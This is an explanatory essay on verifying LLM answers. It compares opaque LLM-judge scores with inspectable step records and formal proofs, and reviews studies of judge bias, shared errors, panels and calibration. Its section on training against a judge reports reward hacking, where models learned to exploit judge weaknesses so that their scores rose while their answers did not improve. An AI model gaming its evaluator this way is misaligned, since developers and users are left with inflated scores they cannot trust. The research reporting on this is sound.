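# Inspectable Verification versus Opaque Model Judgement in High-Stakes Reasoning

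## What a verifier is, and what makes one inspectable

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in medicine, law, finance and mathematics and give arguments for their answers. Some of these answers are wrong, and a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one, so someone or something has to decide which answers people may rely on. A verifier is any procedure that takes an answer or an argument and either accepts it or does not. A pharmacist who double-checks a prescription is a verifier, and so is a program that recomputes a sum.

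Developers often use a second language model as the verifier. It reads the first model's output and returns a score, or a yes or no. This verdict is opaque if it comes without reasons that an outsider could check independently. An inspectable verifier gives its verdict with a record that others can check without trusting the verifier. Opaque verdicts are easy to get for almost any question, but checkable records take work to produce and aren't available for every answer.

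### Two errors, and how to count them

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong answer, and a false rejection when it rejects a right one. Many verifiers decline an answer rather than reject it, meaning they withhold it without marking it wrong. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and coverage is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe a system of the same name that rewrites a model's answer as a list of justified steps, has language models check the steps, and then accepts or declines the answer. They ran it on 65 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test set and compared the answers with the key, which gives counts small enough to work through by hand.

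| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 33 | 1 | 34 |
| Declined | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Total | 59 | 6 | 65 |

Precision is 33/34, or 97.1%, and coverage is 34/65, or 52.3%. The model that wrote the answers was right 59 times out of 65, so accepting every answer would have given a precision of 90.8% at full coverage. The verifier adds information about which answers are more likely to be wrong, since 16.1% of the answers it declined were wrong, compared with 2.9% of those it accepted. These figures are imprecise because only one accepted answer was wrong, and Saldivar and Slivinski put the 95% interval for precision at 85.1% to 99.5%.

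The verifier accepted one wrong answer in six and declined 26 of the 59 right ones. Precision was high partly because there were few wrong answers to catch. If the same error rates held for a weaker model that was wrong half the time, only about 77% of the accepted answers would be correct. Precision measured on one model or set of questions therefore does not carry over to another.

The two ratios also don't show exactly what the verifier accepted or why it declined. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran Theoria on smaller models with freely available weights. In their strongest configuration on GPQA, 87.6% of the accepted answers matched the answer key, but outside language models that audited the accepted arguments without the key passed only 61.0–67.6% of them. A right answer can rest on a bad argument, though no human checked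 the auditors, so some of the gap may be their error. A decline, in turn, is not always a judgement of the argument. In a diagnostic run of 100 problems, 88 ran to completion, and 52 of those ended in a decline because the system never built a valid list of steps for a judge to assess.

Soundness and completeness are properties of the verifier itself. A verifier is sound if it accepts no false claims, or accepts them at no more than a stated error rate. It is complete if it accepts true claims that have adequate support. Precision is an average over the questions tested, whereas a soundness bound holds for each false claim, including one that a model generates adversarially.

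*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that an LLM claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, draws one at random, and checks it against the original records. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the fault, whatever the LLM says in the schedule's defence. Sixty draws bring the chance of missing it below 5%. But more draws also reduce completeness, the chance that a valid schedule is accepted. An organiser who makes a mistake on one check in a hundred will get through sixty without a mistake only about 55% of the time, and any mistake may lead them to reject a valid schedule.

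Related papers use some of these words differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" for whether a model's written reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) uses "completeness" for a guarantee that no answer is missing. In Yin's example, a problem has the solutions 0 and 2, but the system proposes only 2. A verifier that substitutes 2 back into the problem passes this answer even though 0 is missing.

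### Kinds of verifier

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, accept or reject another model's output. Some judges also write out their reasoning before or after the score. A process reward model scores each step of an argument instead of the whole. Developers use these step scores mainly to train models and to choose among candidate answers.

A verifier that works from a step record first lists the argument's steps, each with its own justification, and then checks them one at a time. In Theoria, a justification must be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem.

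A formal proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that tests a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules of logic. The kernel, the part that does the testing, can be very small. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts the kernel of HOL Light, another checker, at several hundred lines of code. The software around a kernel is often elaborate, but users don't have to trust it because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces.

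### The test of inspectability

These verifiers differ in whether a third party can re-check the verdict without trusting the verifier. Computer scientists worked on this problem for ordinary software well before language models arrived. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a program that decides whether a network is bipartite, which means that someone could colour its points red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. A conventional program returns only yes or no, so the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns a witness, a record that the user can check instead of trusting the program. For a yes, the witness is the colouring, and the user checks that no line joins two points of the same colour. For a no, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which cannot be coloured this way because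 the colours would have to alternate around the loop and the starting point would need both.

Even if the program has many bugs, the check fails whenever a bug makes the answer wrong, because a wrong answer has no valid witness. McConnell and colleagues also require that the user understand why the witness proves the claim; a short checking procedure is not enough. A witness that a mechanical procedure can check is a certificate. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes the effect as a transfer of trust from a complex program to a simple one, and gives the example of checking that *a* − *b* is *c* by adding *c* and *b*.

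Bowers and Ludäscher apply the idea to AI in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*. They asked a language model whether 474,397,531 is prime, and it answered yes, based on a short program it had written to try every possible divisor. They don't count this as independent evidence, because a sceptic still has to trust the model's code. That seems a little harsh, since a programmer could read the two lines of code, though most users could not.

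When pressed further, the model produced a certificate. It gave the prime factorization of 474,397,531 − 1, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a second number whose powers, when divided by 474,397,531, leave a pattern of remainders that is possible only if 474,397,531 is prime. The pattern can be checked with elementary arithmetic, without trusting the model. The last version was a proof that Lean could check, including the theorem that makes such certificates work.

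A bare score from an LLM judge is not inspectable. An outsider can rerun the judge or ask a different model, but this only produces another score and doesn't check the first. Yin argues that a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because the same mechanism produces errors in both. A process reward model scores each step, which narrows down where to look, but an outsider can't check those scores either.

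A step record is inspectable to the extent that an outsider can look up the citations, redo the computations and compare the given facts with the question. In Theoria, language models check the record first and make mistakes, but an outsider can check the same record without relying on them.

Formal proofs pass this test most fully. Anyone can recheck a proof with the same kernel or a different one, such as the independently written checker that *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), readers of its Lean proofs have to trust only the kernel and the wording of the theorem, regardless of which model wrote the proof or how well that model explains itself. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes, however, that a bug in the kernel could make it accept a proof of a falsehood, from which every other statement follows. A correct proof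 is also of little use if the formal statement does not mean what was intended.

A verifier that passes the test may still be inaccurate. Yin notes that he ranks verifiers by where their verdicts get their authority, not by how often those verdicts are right. An opaque judge could well make fewer mistakes than an inspectable verifier on the same questions, and only measurement can show whether it does.

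### A child's dose of syrup

Suppose a parent asks a model how much liquid medicine to give a child who weighs 18 kg, at a dose of 15 mg per kg. The model answers 5.4 ml. An LLM judge reads the question and the answer and returns a score of 0.93.

The multiplication is right, since 18 × 15 is 270 mg. But 270 mg comes to 5.4 ml only if the syrup contains 250 mg per 5 ml, and the question didn't include the strength. At 120 mg per 5 ml, the correct volume is 11.25 ml, and a child who got 5.4 ml would receive about 130 mg, less than half the dose. The reverse mistake is more alarming, because a model that assumed the weaker syrup would answer 11.25 ml, and that volume of the stronger syrup contains more than 560 mg, over twice the dose.

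Next to the score of 0.93, a step record of the same answer would look like this:

| Step | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The child weighs 18 kg | Given in the question |
| 2 | The dose is 15 mg per kg | Given in the question |
| 3 | The child needs 270 mg | Computation: 18 × 15 |
| 4 | The syrup holds 250 mg per 5 ml | None |
| 5 | The volume is 5.4 ml | Computation: 270 ÷ 250 × 5 |

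The strength is a hidden premise, an assumption that the argument depends on but that is neither stated nor justified. The record gives it a line of its own, which the model's answer did not, and the last column of that line is empty. Had the record left out step 4, the figure 250 would have appeared in step 5 without a source, which is nearly as easy to notice. A parent with no training can see the gap and knows to read the bottle. The score doesn't show what to check. The missing 0.07 might reflect doubt about the strength, doubt about something else, or nothing in particular. A good LLM judge might well notice the problem and score the answer at 0.2, but someone looking at a 0.93 cannot tell whether the judge considered the strength.

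### Explanation, legibility, faithfulness and evidence

A judge's reasons for an opaque score can be easy to follow without giving the parent a way to check it. Suppose the judge adds, "The child needs 270 mg, and the model correctly converts this to 5.4 ml, so the answer is accurate." This explanation is legible as Emmons and colleagues define the term, because a human can follow the reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats legibility as whether people can understand what an AI agent did, and distinguishes it from auditability, which is whether they can reconstruct it. But the explanation gives no support for the conversion beyond the word "correctly", so the parent still has to trust the judge on that step.

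Faithfulness is a different property. A faithful account reflects the process that actually produced the answer. If the model took 5.4 ml from a similar question in its training data instead of calculating it, a faithful account would show this, but it would be no evidence that 5.4 ml is right. Readable reasoning is often unfaithful, as *Chain of thought is not explainability* argues from earlier studies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the text of correct responses gives hardly any indication of which steps mattered to the result.

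The test of inspectability requires only independent evidence, which bears on the claim whether or not the model is honest about itself. The label on the bottle is such evidence, and so is the multiplication in step 3, even if the model never performed it. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "verifiability without transparency" to mean that a user can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or a derivation of it, without access to the model's internals. A judge's rationale can also contain such evidence, for example a quotation that the reader can look up. That part of the rationale then passes the test because of the quotation, regardless of how fluent the surrounding prose is.

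### What counts as high-stakes

For the choice of a verifier, a use is high-stakes when a false acceptance does much more harm than a declined answer. On GPQA, the verifier reduced the number of wrong answers reaching the user from 6 to 1, but it left 31 questions unanswered, most of which the model had got right. That is about six declined answers for each error prevented, so in this case the verifier is worth using only if an error does more than about six times as much harm as a declined answer.

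Saldivar and Slivinski name financial analysis, legal drafting, medical triage and engineering design as fields where a false acceptance is worse than a declined answer. Triage fits this list a little awkwardly, because an urgent patient who gets no answer may also come to harm. Whether a use is high-stakes in this sense depends on how much more harm a false acceptance does than a declined answer, so grave consequences alone are not enough. In the syrup example, a wrong volume can hurt the child, while a declined answer sends the parent to the label or a pharmacist.

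## How a language model's verdict on another model can fail

To run an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. The developer also specifies a form for the verdict that a program can read, such as a yes or no, a mark on a scale, or a choice between two answers to the same question (a pairwise comparison). For the child's syrup, the criteria might be that the arithmetic is right and that a parent could safely follow the answer, and the judge might return a mark from 0 to 9. In tests, the prompt sometimes includes the correct answer too. A judge that checks new answers in everyday use doesn't have it, because the correct answer isn't yet known.

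Developers use language models as judges mainly because the models are cheap and can handle large volumes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models in five weeks for *Reliability without Validity*. The most expensive model cost $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so it could read a question and answer totalling 2,000 tokens for about one cent.

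The use of language models as judges goes back to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Judges of the GPT-4 class agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on routine comparisons, according to a summary of the study by Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, in the Hindustan Times. The study also reported that judges favoured longer answers and whichever answer came first.

Norman and colleagues reran the comparison on MT-Bench, the test set from that study, using 2,391 pairs of answers that human experts had compared. Each of the 21 judges agreed with the experts on 79–85% of the pairs that the experts didn't call a tie. The agreement looks weaker when corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The best judge had a κ of only 0.51. Chance agreement, to which Norman and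 colleagues attribute the gap, can explain only part of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% observed agreement still gives a κ of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and κ seems to include.

In high-stakes reasoning, a judge's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one matters more than its agreement with people's preferences. JudgeBench tests this ability with pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Tallam's statement that leading judges scored barely better than a coin flip on it is out of date. In the spring of 2026, Norman and colleagues measured scores from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may be able to score higher. Agreement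 on MT-Bench was a poor guide to performance on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is easier in one respect than checking a single answer, because the judge always has a correct answer to compare with the wrong one.

### Position, length and format

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of MT-Bench answers to the judge in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge should choose the first-placed answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of this. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off, choosing one position about 69% of the time. It was also among the most consistent judges, nearly always giving the same verdict when the researchers repeated a comparison. Rerunning a judge without swapping the answers therefore doesn't reveal this bias.

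The order of the answers tends to matter more on hard questions. Swapping them changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs. A developer can run every comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that change, which doubles the number of model calls. Stronger judges generally need this less, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4, which was 8.3 points off an even split between the first and second answers, compared with 4.5 points for the much older GPT-4o.

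Length seems to affect the verdict less than it did in 2023. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used only one rubric and don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

Changes in a text's layout or wording may still affect a judge's verdict. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a RAND Corporation study. They either paraphrased texts from existing test sets or added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, none of which should change the verdict. On HarmBench, which asks whether a response is harmful, the judges gave the expected verdict for 50–62% of the reformatted texts and 72% of the paraphrased ones. On Persuade, a set of school essays marked from 1 to 6, they did so for 35–53%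 of the reformatted texts and 60% of the paraphrased ones. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout affect judges more than changes in wording.

The evidence for this is thin, as the study used only ten items from each of these sets and describes its results as preliminary. The judges gave even unchanged copies of the essays the expected mark only 37.5% of the time, so the low figures for reformatted essays may have little to do with layout. On HarmBench the figure for unchanged copies was 68%, so formatting could have had some effect there.

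In another test, which bears more directly on false acceptance, Dev and colleagues rewrote responses to reverse the correct verdict and checked whether the judges changed their verdicts to match. On FORTRESS, a test set about misuse that threatens public safety, the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time on average, with individual judges ranging from 30% to 70%.

Even a model that has the correct answer can judge a response differently depending on how the response is presented. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave open models the reference answers to almost 4,000 questions in mathematics and the sciences. The models only had to decide whether a response matched the reference, but the general-purpose models' accuracy was still unstable. Results also depended on whether a model saw the whole response or just its final answer.

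A developer can test for all these biases by changing the form of an answer but not its content. This test doesn't reveal a mistake the judge would have made itself, because the judge may accept the wrong answer in any position and any format.

### Errors that judges share with the models they check

The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the judge is a product of two rates:

P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted given wrong)

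Suppose a model gets 16% of its answers wrong and the judge misses 10% of the wrong ones. Then 1.6% of all answers are wrong and accepted. If shared blind spots raise the judge's miss rate to 50%, that share rises to 8%. The miss rate would reach 50% if four in nine of the model's errors came from misconceptions that the judge shares, and the judge accepted all of those but still caught 90% of the rest.

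Measured miss rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites an LLM verifier with a false-positive rate of 33.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If this is the share of wrong answers accepted, the wrong answers this verifier let through would make up 5.4% of all answers in the example. The review also cites a verifier that had a false-positive rate of 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of the correct answers.

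The formula is harder to use because the judge's miss rate also depends on which model made the errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, since people as well as models choose some wrong options more often than others. But agreement also varied between pairs of models. It was higher when both models came from the same developer, and higher when both were accurate, even if they came from different developers.

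Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the other models' answers, which is about the simplest judge possible. A wrong answer passes whenever the judge has made the same mistake. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

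A judge that reads the whole solution catches only some of the errors that it would have made itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models checked solutions by themselves, by models of the same family (a developer's line of related models) and by models of other families. They leaned towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Across families too, they accepted more wrong answers from models more similar to themselves.

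This could still be ordinary leniency, since a verifier that accepts almost everything will accept its own errors too. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this on questions about medical images. The analysis used only wrong answers and controlled for how lenient each verifier was, which model had written the answer, and the question itself. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

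The result doesn't hold for every model and task. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems. Gemini was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, as one would expect from this kind of bias. But GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, and was better at finding them in its own.

The bias also appears when judges score quality instead of correctness. Researchers use the term "preference leakage" for a judge's bias towards related models, where the two are the same model, belong to the same family, or one was trained on the other's outputs. According to Tallam's summary of peer-reviewed work from 2024 and 2025, judges score their own output higher than human annotators do, and preference leakage is pervasive in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used rankings of language models.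 Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so a company that uses the larger model as the judge may get inflated scores without knowing it.

### Stronger judges and judges that reason first

The JudgeBench scores show that stronger judges make fewer errors, but the models that need checking are also getting stronger, and their mistakes are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to solve problems and to check solutions. As the solvers became stronger, the verifiers caught a smaller share of their errors. Better problem-solvers were generally better verifiers, but the advantage was clearest on problems of medium difficulty. On the easiest and hardest problems, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for checking a strong solver's answers.

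These models are old, and current judges may well do better on the same problems, but *Hard2Verify* found a similar pattern with newer models. All three of its verifiers found errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, and Claude Sonnet 4 could not reliably find errors in the stronger models' solutions.

A better model lowers P(wrong) but can raise P(accepted given wrong). If the share of answers that are wrong falls from 16% to 8%, but the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts rises from 10% to 20%, then 1.6% of all answers are still both wrong and accepted. A developer can respond by using a stronger judge, unless the model being judged is already the strongest available.

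Letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict also helps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that Qwen3-8B made the same choice as a much larger judge in 85.0% of pairwise comparisons when it reasoned first and 79.8% when it didn't. Reasoning gives the judge a chance to redo a calculation or notice a missing step. It helps less with errors from a shared misconception, because the judge may reason from the same false assumption. The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study all reasoned before their verdicts, and they still caught fewer of the strong models' errors.

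### Panels from different developers

If one judge has blind spots, a developer can use several and take a majority vote. This works well when the judges make their mistakes independently. Three independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would produce a wrong majority on less than 2% of items.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Each judge chose between two responses, and the researchers compared the choices with trusted labels. They then calculated the average correlation ρ between the errors of each pair of judges, and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

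*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 the effective number is the actual number *n*, and with ρ = 1 it is one, however many judges vote. Ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. For a smaller set of 400 pairs from the RewardBench test set, Hossain and colleagues compared several panels:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
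|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges come from different companies, but a vote among them was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average judge. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their error rate is 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, so when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. A second opinion from another company would therefore catch only about 40% of the first judge's errors, whereas an independent judge of the same accuracy would catch 92%. On 300 pairs from a separate safety set, voting slightly reduced accuracy, from 71% for the average judge to 68% for the majority.

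Some items may be hard for every judge, which could explain the correlation among them. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the open models' errors, and the correlation among the frontier judges on RewardBench barely changed. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because the items that are hard for a weak model may differ from those that are hard for a strong one. The researchers don't claim to have identified the cause.

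Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent, but doesn't necessarily make its verdicts better. In the table, the panel of eleven has the highest effective number, which measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, but its vote is less accurate than that of the three frontier judges because its weaker members are wrong so often.

Other studies of panels have found similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total). If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Some of these items may have doubtful labels, but a user who saw only the votes would have considered all 51 among the safest verdicts in the set. Dev and colleagues tested panels of three judges on 32 transcripts of AI agents at work, which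 they had edited to break or satisfy the rubric. The best panel was right on 90.6% of them, the same as the best single judge.

Different kinds of judge may make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with a large reasoning budget. An "error" here is a disagreement with human raters, so the cause could be a bias in the judges, an unstated convention among the raters, or disagreement between the raters. The data could not separate these explanations.

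Panels are still better than letting a model check itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from using verifiers from other model families. But agreement between judges is weak evidence when they may all have made the same assumption. If three judges all assume that the child's syrup contains 250 mg per 5 ml, they will all approve 5.4 ml, and someone would have to check the label on the bottle to find the error.

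### Training a model against a judge

Developers also use judges to train models. The model writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is useful for tasks such as essay writing, where no program can check the result. But training also rewards anything the judge wrongly scores highly. When a model's scores rise this way without its answers getting better, researchers call it reward hacking.

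Liu and colleagues used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They trained smaller judges on its scores, some to reason before scoring and some not, and then trained other models against those judges. Models trained against the judges that did not reason learned to hack the reward. Their scores from the training judge rose almost to the maximum, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed this but didn't prevent it.

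The judges' test results had given little warning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest judge without reasoning had scored 87.8 for agreement with the large judge, and the best reasoning judge had scored 89.3. Ordinary test sets contain answers that nobody has optimised against the judge, so they can't show how reliable it will be once training starts to exploit its weaknesses.

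Models trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to the large judge as well, so these judges seemed at first to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges and was not answering the requests well. Changing the large judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't help. The same model also beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

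GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have scored the model lower. The experiments also used general writing and instruction tasks, and reward hacking might be harder where answers are definitely right or wrong. Even so, a judge's miss rate before training poorly predicts its miss rate afterwards. Training against a judge mainly removes the errors it catches, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it accepts.

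## Why checkable reasons matter when mistakes are costly

A defender of opaque judges can accept that today's judges make mistakes and share many of them, and reply that developers should build better judges and measure them properly. The argument for inspectable verifiers therefore has to hold even against an opaque judge with a good record. It has four premises:

1. A verifier's average accuracy does not tell the people affected by a verdict whether that verdict is right.
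2. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to find an error in it, contest it and repair it.
3. An opaque verifier's error rate can change without anyone noticing, because the inputs change or because someone games the verifier.
4. A check that requires trust in a second model moves the question of trust to that model without settling it.

If these premises hold, people should prefer a verifier with checkable reasons wherever a false acceptance does much more harm than a declined answer.

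Inspectable verifiers may not make fewer mistakes than opaque judges, and the argument for them doesn't assume that they do. Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. They also had two language models score the answers. Of the 105 answers each model scored highest, 97 were right for one model and 98 for the other. The differences from Theoria's result are well within chance.

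### One verdict and the average

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that developers typically measure accuracy as an average over many inputs, which doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Someone who receives one of the 105 accepted answers knows that between 1 in 15 and 1 in 12 are wrong, depending on the verifier, but not whether theirs is. They can learn little more from an opaque judge, but a step record at least lets them look for an error.

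The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because a parent who reads the strength of a child's syrup off the bottle is also relying on an average. Pharmacies occasionally mislabel bottles, so the parent has no guarantee either. The label is still better evidence than a judge's score, because it concerns this particular bottle and because wrong labels are presumably much rarer than 1 in 15. The premise is true, but it applies to nearly all evidence outside mathematics, and an opaque verifier with a low enough error rate might still be adequate.

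### The case for relying on a good record

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if they don't understand the process. For example, most people trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this view to medical AI and call it computational reliabilism. In one example, an opaque system calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff have good reason to believe a dose is right if a reliable algorithm produced it. More formally, a reliable process is more likely to produce trustworthy results in the future than an unreliable one that has been lucky so far. This comparison doesn't establish how reliable a dosing system has to be.

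The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma list tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model, a record of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. *Beyond transparency* (2025) uses the example of an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals to show why this evidence can be better than seeing how an algorithm works. Someone who can see how the algorithm reached its result may take that as a reason to believe it, even though the external evidence would show that the algorithm is unreliable.

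Medicine already depends heavily on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) quote the philosopher Alex John London on both drugs, though they disagree with him. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that offsets the extra errors.

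Plausible reasons can also do harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed more extensive surgery would prevent the cancer from returning. Anyone could have read their reasons, but the mistake came to light only when clinical trials showed that smaller operations worked as well.

Human experts are often opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues cite John Zerilli and his co-authors, who argue that people are frequently wrong about their own motives and reasoning, and make up a rationale afterwards. If patients accept this opacity from doctors, it seems inconsistent to demand more transparency from a machine.

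In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) identify a weakness in the comparison with drugs: aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Drugs must also pass trials that measure what happens to patients, while a model judge's record usually comes from test sets.

The objection that human experts are opaque too is harder to answer. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. A doctor who can't explain what made her suspect an infection can still point to the blood test. The opacity of experts is therefore a good argument against demanding faithful explanations from machines, but not against demanding justifications, which are all an inspectable verifier has to provide.

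### Measuring a judge like an instrument

A reliabilist would treat an LLM judge like a medical test. People can correct for a test's false positives without knowing what causes them, as long as someone has measured how often they occur.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out how to do this. People mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, and the judge then marks the same answers. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of right answers that it accepts. Its false-positive rate, α, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts this share of its answers:

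*q* = *s*θ + α(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the model's accuracy, corrected for the judge's errors:

θ = (*q* − α)/(*s* − α)

As a judge on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.844 and a false-positive rate of 0.402. If it accepted 60% of another model's answers, that model's true accuracy would be (0.60 − 0.402)/0.442, or about 45%. The share of accepted answers that were right would be 0.844 × 0.45/0.60, or about 63%. A user who knows this figure has a much better idea of how far to trust an accepted answer.

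The correction works only if *s* and α differ, and a judge can have high accuracy even when they are equal. Suppose a judge accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time. The judge's accuracy is 90%, but *s* and α are both 1, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct.

Choi and colleagues found milder versions of this problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, where eight models each judged the other seven. Claude Sonnet 5's judgements of GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. To estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy using this judge, people would have to label about four times as many answers as they would to measure it directly with the same precision.

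Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model needed fewer human labels than direct marking, and on MMMU-Pro none did. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the small model Llama-3.1-8B, would save about 31% of the labels. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes unlimited automated judgements and leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers for calibration.

These results concern the effort needed to estimate a model's overall accuracy. A developer who needs a verdict on each of a million answers can't replace the judge by checking a sample, but can use the sample to find out how far to trust the judge.

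Calibration resolves most of the objection about averages. It gives the user a tested probability that an accepted answer is right, and if that probability is high enough for the stakes, it is reasonable to rely on the answer. It also partly resolves the objection about trusting a second model, because that trust is now based on human labels. It helps much less when someone has to find a particular error or when the judge's error rate has changed.

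### Finding an error and repairing it

Suppose a judge is right 99% of the time when it accepts an answer, and it accepts 5.4 ml as the dose of the child's syrup. Knowing that rate doesn't help the parent find a mistake. With the step record, the parent can see that the syrup's strength has no source, check the bottle and redo only the last step.

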